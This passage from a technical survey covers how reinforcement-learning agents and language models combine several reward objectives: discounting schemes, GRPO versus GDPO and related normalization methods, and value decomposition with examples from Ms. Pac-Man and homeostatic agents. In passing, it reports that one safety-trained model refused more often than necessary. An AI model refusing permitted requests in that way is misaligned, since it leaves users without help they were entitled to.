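The repair makes the agent keep to its original plan, but the owner may come to dislike that plan. The weight on play falls much faster than the weight on work. By the eleventh day, the agent would choose a day of play only if it earned more than 107, instead of 0.5. A robot that discounted speed steeply and its own condition only slightly would soon give speed almost no weight, although the owner would still want each day's parcels on time.

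Pitis calls this a "first period dictatorship" because the preferences at the first step govern all later ones. One alternative is the single fixed policy that is best on average over time. For the procrastinator, that policy is to work every day, which has a value of 3.00. But playing on the first day raises the value at that point to 3.20 and does no harm later, so Pitis rejects this solution too.

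Another option is to reset the factors every N steps. The procrastinator would then play once at the start of each period and work for the rest of it. Pitis prefers a smoother compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the influence of old preferences fades gradually:

yᵢ ← η(yᵢ·γᵢ/γ_c) + (1 − η)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight the objective would have if the agent started over now, and η is a number between 0 and 1. The agent follows the original plan forever if η = 1, and past preferences have no influence if η = 0.

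In Pitis's numerical example, the procrastinator gradually stops valuing constant play over the first ten steps and comes to value occasional play, which earns a reward only after a long enough break. The last column gives the value of each plan, judged by the procrastinator's tastes at the first step.

| η | Resulting plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play 5 times, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
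| 0.5 | Play 3 times, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work 14 times, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work 50 times, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the agent gives up almost nothing by its original standards and still eventually adopts its new tastes. The result is attractive but comes from one small example. The axioms also don't determine η, which is itself an exchange rate between earlier and later preferences.

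They don't determine the combined discount factor γ_c either. Pitis suggests using the highest of the individual factors, or rescaling the weights at each step so they add up to 1, but regards the choice as an open ethical question. The choice doesn't affect the agent's behaviour in the basic repair, because γ_c cancels out of the total, but it can in historical discounting, where γ_c doesn't cancel.

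### Slow effects and different discount factors

The theorem doesn't apply when the objectives share a discount factor. The ratio γᵢ/γ_c can then be 1 for every objective, so the weights never need to change and an ordinary weighted sum satisfies all four axioms. Bahmani and colleagues likewise merge people with equal discount factors by adding their rewards.

Objectives can therefore work on different time scales without causing this problem. In the ten-mission example, hard driving helps immediately while the wear reduces deliveries for the rest of the robot's life, yet a parcel counts the same whenever it arrives. The battery agent applies a discount factor of 0.995 to all its penalties. Slow bearing failure alone doesn't justify giving longevity its own discount factor, because it affects when the harm occurs, not how much the designer values later outcomes relative to earlier ones.

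When Klinkhammer and colleagues write about balancing performance, longevity and safety "across different timelines", they may only mean that some consequences arrive later than others. One reward can handle that if the state includes a clock and a record of wear. Pitis's problem arises when the people an agent serves differ in patience, or when one person is more patient about some goods than others. Pitis also asks whether there is an objective rate of time preference that everyone ought to use. An agent that used such a rate would avoid the conflict, but it would no longer follow people's actual preferences.

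## What is lost when rewards are added before the agent learns?

A reward can express the right trade-off and still not produce the right behaviour, because the agent also has to learn from it. Developers of language models often face this problem, for example when they want answers that are correct, short and properly formatted. They usually add the scores for these goals together before the model learns from them. In 2026 several research groups argued that this discards information the model could use.

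### Learning from a group of answers

Most of this work concerns *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a training method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each one. If there are several objectives, the program adds up their scores. GRPO then compares each total with the rest of the group:

advantage = (answer's total − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

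The standard deviation measures how spread out the totals are. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.82, and the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four totals are the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

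Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves computation.

### Two groups that GRPO can't tell apart

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when rewards are added together, a model can get the same push towards an answer that met one goal as towards an answer that met both. In its example, the model writes two answers, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards, such as one for correctness and one for format. Each answer's advantage is its total's distance from the group mean, divided by the standard deviation. In one group the totals are 0 and 1. Each is 0.5 from the mean and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. In another group the totals are 0 and 2. Each is 1 from the mean and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

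Their method, *group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization* (GDPO), calculates an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the advantages:

| Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |

In the first group, the answers differ on only one reward, so the other contributes 0 to the advantages. In the second group, they differ on both, so the advantages are twice as large. A last step rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

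In this example the loss comes from dividing by the standard deviation, not from adding the rewards. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 in the first group and ±1 in the second. A single reward that could be 0, 1 or 2 would have the same problem under GRPO.

### What the addition itself discards

Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) train models to describe images, with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. In *BalCapRL*, they prove that if the rewards are added first and the other answers in the group are held fixed, two answers with the same total get the same advantage, whatever combination of rewards produced it. This is because the group's mean and standard deviation then depend on the answer only through its total. Under GDPO, the advantage is a sum of separate functions, one for each reward, so answers with equal totals can get different advantages.

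This is the same objection to merging rewards, but the proof doesn't show that the lost information would have improved training. If the designer really values two answers equally, giving them the same advantage is correct.

GDPO doesn't always recover the information either. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are all 0, and they write that GDPO's advantages would not be 0. That is true for each reward separately, but the advantages are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, so they cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights. *GD²PO* (2026) makes a similar criticism of GDPO's final sum and proposes first discarding answers whose rewards conflict severely.

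When GDPO separates answers with equal totals, it does so by changing how much each reward counts relative to the other. Suppose a designer gives equal weight to correctness and brevity, each scored from 0 to 1. In a group of three answers, two have (correctness, brevity) scores of (0, 0.4) and (1, 0.6). The third is either correct but long, (1, 0), or wrong but short, (0, 1).

| Third answer | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
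|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | 0.58 − 1.09 = −0.51 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | −0.58 + 1.09 = 0.51 |

GDPO discourages the correct answer and encourages the wrong one. The brevity scores vary less than the correctness scores, so dividing by their standard deviation makes each unit of brevity count for almost twice as much as a unit of correctness. The designer asked for equal weights, but GDPO's effective weights depend on how much each score varies in the group.

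### The GDPO experiments

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether this rescaling helps. Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, was for the format of the output, and another, from −3 to 3, was for calling the right tools with the right inputs. They trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on a standard test of tool use.

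| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division fixes the two-answer example, but in practice the model never learned the format. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so without rescaling it may have outweighed the format reward.

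In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. These are the results on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition:

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
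| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter, but GDPO lost less accuracy. With GRPO, the smallest model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps, while with GDPO it kept rising. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one.

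Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems. With one reward for passing tests and another for staying within the length limit, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four test sets by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a third reward for code that ran without errors, GDPO's pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but it had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers. On CodeContests, for example, errors fell from 3.9% to 2.5% and overlong answers from 19.3% to 15.8%.

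Ye and colleagues found a much larger difference in image captioning. They trained a 3B model on three equally weighted rewards, with and without normalizing each reward separately. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful a caption is for answering questions, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
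| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Rewards normalized separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Adding the rewards first made the model worse than it had been before training. The comparison used only one set of weights, so it doesn't show that every weighted sum would have failed. GDPO changes the effective weights, and a designer might have found better fixed weights by searching.

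*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that kept the scores separate only in the reward model. The researchers trained a reward model to score answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then averaged the four scores for GRPO. They compared it with a reward model that predicted only the combined score. With a 0.5B language model, the single score led to slightly higher safety (0.72 against 0.70), but meaningfulness dropped by 0.02 and the model refused somewhat more often than necessary. With the four-part reward model, meaningfulness rose by 0.04. The language model received one number either way, so if the effect is real, it comes from training the reward model on separate labels. The differences are small, and the researchers ran this comparison only on their smallest model.

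### When an easy reward dominates

In the mathematics experiments, keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped.

Liu and colleagues tried lowering the weight on length, as a designer naturally would, on the 7B model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. That share rose clearly only when the length weight reached 0.25.

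One reason may be how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and two of them are short. The total rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 if length has a weight of 1, and 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0 if it has a weight of 0.25. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the totals, so the advantages are 0.87 and −0.87 in both cases. The same cancellation happens whenever only one reward varies within a group. GDPO applies the weights after normalizing each reward, so they don't cancel at that stage, but its final rescaling can undo much of the effect of changing a weight if only the length reward varies within most groups in the batch.

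The remedy is a *conditioned reward*, which the model receives for the easier goal only if its score on the harder goal reaches a threshold. Here the model got the length reward only for a correct answer:

| Answer | Plain sum | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

With equal weights, the plain sum treats a short wrong answer as no worse than a long correct one. Few designers would want that, so part of the problem is the goal the reward expresses. But a weight of 0.5 on length ranks the correct answer higher, and using it barely changed the 7B model's behaviour, so there is also a problem with learning.

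With the conditioned reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model had scored before training. Overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers too long. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers.

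Ye and colleagues used a similar condition for captions, rewarding the model for good writing only if its caption was between half and twice the length of a reference caption. Without a length rule, the model learned to write shorter captions than it had before training, possibly because short captions contain fewer mistakes.

A conditioned reward is still a scalar, but it makes the value of one goal depend on another, as OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety scores does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, recommends conditioned rewards. It records four attempts to use GDPO, none of which beat a scalar reward whose secondary parts counted only when the answer was correct. This was not a controlled comparison, since one attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory. The results still suggest that normalizing every reward separately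 can weaken the signal for correctness.

### Objectives that the model has already mastered

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that models learn different objectives at different speeds, and that GDPO can make this problem worse. In the paper's tool-use training, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was only starting to rise. Once a model has mastered an objective, its answers all score about the same, and the small differences that remain are mostly noise. GDPO divides by the standard deviation, so it enlarges these differences until they count as much as real ones.

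The following numbers match an example in their paper. Four answers score almost the same on a mastered objective, and only the first succeeds on an objective the model is still learning. (The standard deviation here is the population version, which gives slightly larger advantages than the one in the earlier examples.)

| Answer | Mastered | Still learning | Total | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
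| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.90 | −1.41 + 1.73 = 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 − 0.58 = −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 − 0.58 = −0.58 |

The first answer is the best, with a total almost twice as high as any other. GDPO still gives the second answer a larger advantage because of a difference of 0.1 on the mastered objective. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a general form of this problem for GRPO, in which dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards makes the updates disproportionately noisy when those rewards vary little.

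He and colleagues' method, *stage-aware dynamic weighting* (SAW), gives less weight to objectives whose scores vary little. It measures variation by the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ:

CVₖ = σₖ ÷ μₖ

wₖ = CVₖ ÷ (CV₁ + … + CVₙ)

The training program recalculates these weights for every batch. With GRPO, it multiplies each reward by its weight before adding the rewards together. With GDPO, it multiplies the weights by the number of objectives and applies them to the separate advantages. If the four answers above were the whole batch, the CVs would be 0.037 and 1.73, so the mastered objective would get about 2% of the weight. With GDPO, the first answer's advantage would rise to 3.33 and the second's would fall to −1.07.

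The gains in the experiments were small. On a newer version of the tool-use test, He and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3B | 34.57% | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

SAW added between 0.08 and 1.04 percentage points. With the 3B model, plain GDPO scored below GRPO, the opposite of what Liu et al. found with a model of the same size and similar rewards. He et al. averaged four evaluations, which reduces the noise from testing but doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

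The 1.5B model was also trained to summarize Reddit posts, with another language model scoring quality and conciseness out of 10 each. SAW raised the combined score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The model mastered neither objective early in this task, so the gain can't have come from suppressing one it had already mastered.

SAW's clearest advantage is that it lengthened each training step by less than 3%. Lu and colleagues' method for changing weights, which compares how each objective would change the model, lengthened each step by 159% to 189%. SAW's accuracy was about the same or slightly better.

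Even when a reward varies little, the remaining variation can still be meaningful. Suppose a model earns 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and 99% of its answers are safe. The CV of the safety reward is 0.10. An objective that the model meets half the time has a CV of 1, so safety would get only about 9% of the weight, even though the unsafe 1% of answers might matter most. The designer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but would have to anticipate the problem. He et al. tested the method with only two objectives at a time.

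### Later comparisons

Other groups have since compared these methods, with mixed results. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards for things such as valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. Their own method, CorrGRPO, still adds the rewards first. It changes only the divisor, replacing the standard deviation of the total with a figure based on how strongly the rewards are correlated. These are the average pass rates on four programming tests:

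| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only with the largest model. CorrGRPO did best at every size, although it still gives two answers with the same total reward the same advantage. It divides by the same number for every answer in a group, which changes how strongly each prompt affects the model but not how the answers rank. Hu and colleagues therefore improved the results without recovering any information lost by adding the rewards. This suggests that the scale of the updates may explain part of the benefit that others attribute to keeping rewards separate.

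Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, found larger differences in the same direction as the original papers. Their method, SA-MRPO, normalizes each reward separately and multiplies its weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the fraction of the possible reward the model already earns and γ sets how strongly mastered objectives lose weight. They trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly, with two or three training runs per method. Their comparison includes GD²PO and *DVAO* (2026), which adjusts each reward's weight according to how much that reward varies.

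| Method | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length, which is good independent support for Liu and colleagues. SAW and SA-MRPO were more accurate than GDPO, but their answers were about 75% longer, so their higher accuracy may partly reflect a different trade-off between accuracy and length. Only SA-MRPO was more accurate on average than the untrained model, and its lead of about two points was no larger than the typical variation between its training runs.

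*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also provides some support for normalizing rewards separately, in image generation. Training on only prompt faithfulness or only human preference made the other worse, while training on both with GDPO improved both. Overall, normalizing rewards separately often helps, especially when they differ greatly in scale or spread, but it doesn't reliably beat adding them first.

### Changing the weights during training

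SAW and SA-MRPO adjust the weights during training according to what the model has learned. They don't respond to changes in what the owner wants, so they don't solve the problem of the frozen exchange rate. If the hospital's delivery robot were trained with SAW, the weight on wear would fall once the robot had learned to drive gently, even if wear mattered as much as ever. Like a Lagrange multiplier, the weights also stop adjusting when training ends, so the robot would still drive gently on its last day.

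Changing the weights during training can also change the final trade-off between the goals. When Wang and colleagues raised γ from 0.75 to 1, the average correctness reward rose from 0.533 to 0.540 and the average length reward fell from 0.923 to 0.899. The designer's stated weights were the same in both cases, so γ also affects how much of one goal is traded for the other, and someone has to choose its value.

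These methods also don't set the trade-off according to what matters most for each prompt. SAW and SA-MRPO use the same weights for every prompt in a batch, whether it asks for a poem or for medical advice. GDPO's effective weights differ between prompts, but only because the scores vary by different amounts. To make safety count for more in medical answers, the designer would have to write that into the reward, for example by letting the weights depend on the prompt.

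A trade-off that changes partway through an answer or a conversation is even harder to handle. GRPO and GDPO apply the same advantage to every token in an answer. Song and colleagues compared their dementia-care model with a GDPO baseline, which combined the feedback from all the turns of a conversation into one score before normalizing it. If a patient became upset halfway through, the training signal didn't distinguish the replies that had helped from those that had made things worse. Their method assigns credit to each turn.

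All these methods keep the separate scores only while calculating the update. The trained model stores no separate estimates of its correctness, length or safety, so an owner can't re-weight them as the hospital could with a robot that had learned separate values.

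## Does splitting the reward produce balanced behaviour?

The delivery robot at the junction used *value decomposition*, which means it had a separate value estimate for each part of its reward and combined the estimates to choose a corridor. A model trained with GDPO does not do this.

The combined value is correct only if all the estimates describe the same future behaviour. The robot's three estimates did, because each was based on the robot following its usual policy after the junction. If a separate learner handles each part, the learners' estimates may be based on different future behaviour, and their values can add up to more than the robot could ever obtain.

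### Hovering between two goals

Suppose the robot has enough charge for one more delivery, to either ward A or ward B. Either delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the shift. The robot can also wait a step without using any charge. One learner receives the reward for ward A and another the reward for ward B, both with a discount factor of 0.9. Each learner calculates the value of an action as if the robot will then do whatever is best for that learner's ward.

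| Action | Learner for A | Learner for B | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | At most 0.9 |

Waiting has the highest sum, so the robot waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and it never delivers the parcel. The learner for A calculates its values as if the robot will go to A next, and the learner for B as if it will go to B, but the robot can't do both.

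Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an *attractor*. The cause is a general inequality:

maxₐ Q_A(a) + maxₐ Q_B(a) ≥ maxₐ [Q_A(a) + Q_B(a)]

On the left side, each learner uses the action it values most, while on the right side all the learners share one action. The more the learners disagree, the more the left side overstates the reward the agent can get.

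Laroche and colleagues compare the problem to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. The robot can also get stuck when one goal is clearly better. If a delivery to A is worth 3 and a delivery to B is worth 1, going to A scores 3 and waiting scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.6. Choosing at random between equally good actions wouldn't help, because waiting scores higher than going to A.

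The same thing can happen to an agent that has to move around. Suppose there is a wall to its south and a piece of fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. With γ = 0.9, the summed value of moving is 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36, and the summed value of pushing against the wall is 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. It would move if γ were below 0.5.

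Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For an agent that can move in four directions, that limit is 1/3. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.002% of its value, so this remedy won't help an owner who wants the robot to protect its bearings for months.

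A task has no attractors at any discount factor if no action is worse for any goal than wasting a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition, because work on one job needn't undo work on another. Driving doesn't meet it, because moving towards one ward can take the robot away from the other.

### Making the learners share a future

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had already described a fix. It builds an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward. Every subagent reports a value for each action, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. With Q-learning, each subagent learns its values as if it would choose the next action itself, which makes the agent's behaviour suboptimal. The agent reaches the best policy for the whole task if the subagents instead use Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

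In the two-ward example, waiting brings neither learner a reward, so with Sarsa its value would fall towards 0 for both, and the robot would eventually set off, perhaps for A. From then on, waiting for one step would be worth 0.9 to the learner for A and 0 to the learner for B. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 for leaving at once.

This fix weakens one of the main reasons for splitting a reward, which is that each learner can leave most of the world out of its state. Laroche and colleagues tested several methods in Pac-Boy, a game in which the agent collects fruit from up to 75 places in a maze while two ghosts move at random. The whole game has about 10²⁸ states, but a learner responsible for one fruit needs only the agent's position and whether the fruit is still there, which makes 152 combinations. Such a learner can't predict that the agent will turn back because of a ghost, since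 its state doesn't include the ghosts. Laroche and colleagues prove that learners that predict the agent's combined choice reach the best policy if they all receive the full state, but this guarantee doesn't extend to learners with partial states.

A simpler way to make the learners agree about the future is to have them all assume that the agent will move at random. Their values then add up correctly, but only as values for an agent that moves that way. An agent that chose its actions by these values would avoid crossing a bridge, because random steps there could end in a fall.

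| What each learner assumes | γ | Behaviour in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|
| It will control every later action | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| It will control every later action | 0.9 | Went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close |
| Later actions will be random | 0.9 | Rarely ate all the fruit |
| The agent will follow the combined values | 0.9 | Near-optimal, with some trouble finishing the last fruit |

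The short-sighted agent in the first row tended to finish about 20 turns sooner than the one in the last row. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because it could no longer detect distant fruit. The agent whose learners predicted the combined choice did better than the short-sighted agent even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

Another of their experiments helps explain why designers might accept the wrong values. On a small grid with five pieces of fruit, an agent that calculated the true values exactly did much better than one that added up self-centred values. But when neural networks had to learn the values from only 1,000 examples, the self-centred values were easier to learn, especially when the network predicted each part separately. An agent may therefore behave better using self-centred values if its network can't learn the true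 ones, as long as γ is not close to 1.

### The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to a much harder game, Ms. Pac-Man. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward. The program learned nearly 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one place in a maze, assuming that later moves would be random. It multiplied these values by what each object was worth and added up the results.

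| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The designers also gave the program the positions of the objects and set the multipliers by hand, so splitting wasn't its only advantage. A standard learner given the same positions scored only 2,423 and 589, so the positions alone can't explain the result. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, which gives a cleaner comparison, an agent with a separate value for each fruit location learned clearly better than a standard learner with an identical network.

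An earlier version of the Ms. Pac-Man program shows how adding values can go wrong even without an attractor. Ordinary pellets had a multiplier of 10 and dangerous ghosts −1,000, which van Seijen and colleagues considered a fair balance between scoring and surviving. The program reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets were left, their combined value was too small to outweigh the ghosts, so the program avoided the ghosts and had difficulty finishing levels. This problem grew as the program learned more about the ghosts.

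The researchers solved this by rescaling the combined value of everything that earns points to between 0 and 1, and changing the ghost multiplier to −10. The last few pellets could then attract the program about as strongly as a full maze. In effect, the weight of points relative to danger now changed during the level. This changing weight was in the code that combined the values, so anyone who read only the list of rewards would have missed it.

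### One policy with several value estimates

A designer can avoid competing learners by training one policy and using the separate values only to evaluate it. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) does this with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for controlling robots. Its version, SAC-D, estimates a separate value for each component of the reward, but the policy still maximizes the weighted sum.

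At first the split version, SAC-D, did significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because its value estimates could be too low. To guard against optimistic estimates, SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. The first version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each component separately, which could make the total lower than either network's. Suppose one network estimates two components at 5 and 1, and the other estimates them at 2 and 4. Both totals are 6, but the lower estimates, 2 and 1, add up to 3. The corrected version takes all its estimates from whichever network has the lower total.

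A further change kept the updates for different components from working against each other. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC across eight simulated control tasks, although its scores varied more. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, SAC-D without the second change did worse than every other version. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to learn more about the agent without making it perform worse, and on average they succeeded.

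One way to measure what drives a decision is to calculate each component's *influence*, meaning how much the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were removed. A component can have a high value but little influence. If the robot expects ten more deliveries whichever corridor it takes, those deliveries don't affect its choice of corridor. An owner who looked only at the largest value could therefore misunderstand why the robot chose its corridor.

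In one run, a two-legged robot had to walk across rough ground while the reward weights stayed constant. The reward for moving forward usually had the most influence, but the penalty for falling had more when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck.

The separate values also helped the researchers find faults. In a simulated moon landing, the reward for landing arrived many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed in the meantime. The agent couldn't tell how long it had been waiting, so its estimate of the landing reward stayed flat. The estimate improved when the researchers added a timer that started when the craft stopped moving. This fault is another example of the complaint about missing information, and it would have been harder to spot with all nine components added together.

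The walking robot had a different fault. It learned to stand still because the penalty for falling had so much influence early in training. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robot learned to walk sooner. They had wanted a weight of 1 from the start and used the lower weights only to help the robot learn.

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that re-weighting the estimates doesn't show what the agent would do after further training, a limit that also applied to the stored values for Gentle.

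### One learner for each need

Animals have to keep several internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, close to a target. This is called *homeostasis*, and it differs from ordinary reward maximization because too much is as bad as too little. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent balances such needs better with a separate learner for each.

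The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had four internal levels, all starting at 0.5 with a target of 5. Each level fell by 0.004 at every step and rose when the agent was near the matching resource. If it stayed beside one resource, the other three levels ran down. The agent had 30,000 steps to learn, with no restarts.

An undivided agent used one network and one reward for reducing its overall distance from the four targets. A divided agent had four networks, each with a reward for one level, and chose the action with the highest value summed across the networks. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

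The undivided agent did better when it spent longer acting at random at the start, up to 10,000 steps. The divided agent needed almost no random exploration to match or beat it. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that actions driven by one learner provide exploration for the others. When thirst drives the agent's movement, for example, the learner for food gets experience from places it would not have led the agent to.

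Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything either agent had experienced. The divided agent kept the other three levels near their targets. The undivided agent lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

This looks like strong evidence for splitting, but the undivided agent's reward formula offers another explanation. The agent earned a reward by lowering

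D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is a level's distance from its target. Suppose one level is 1 unit off and the rest are on target. Correcting it lowers D from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. Now fix another level at 20, which is 15 units off. Correcting the first level lowers D only from √(15⁴ + 1) to √(15⁴), for a reward of about 0.002. The separate learner for that level would still earn 1.

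The undivided agent had therefore lost nearly all its reward for looking after the other needs. A scalar reward that added up four separate penalties would not have had this problem. The experiment shows that one way of merging the needs was fragile, not that every scalar reward would be.

Both agents also used a discount factor of 0.5, which Dulberg and colleagues chose because it suited the undivided agent best. A low discount factor also made hovering less likely, because each of the four learners assumed that it would control later actions. The comparison doesn't show how the divided agent would do if it had to plan further ahead.

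*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the tests to a variety of environments. The divided agents again adapted better to change and coped better with larger numbers of needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, takes these results as a sign that separate learners are more efficient in complex environments.

### Choosing the parts

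In all these experiments, a person first decided how to split the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues note that there are infinitely many ways, and recommend parts that each depend on only a few features of the state. This helps learning, but the easiest parts to learn may not be the ones the owner cares about. For example, the hospital could split its robot's reward by ward. Each learner would have a simple task, but the owner couldn't use any of them to find out how much wear to expect.

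A learner with narrow inputs can also lack information that affects its part of the reward. If the learner for wear has no data on visitors, it may favour the main corridor for its smooth floor without accounting for how often the robot will have to brake there.

Adding values works badly when one goal affects the worth of another. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) mentions the economists' example of left and right shoes, which are worth almost nothing alone but are useful as a pair. Separate values for left and right shoes can't add up to the worth of a pair. Since a component may be any function of the state, the designer can fix this by making "pairs" its own component, but only after noticing that the two goals are connected.

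### The arbitrator's own goal

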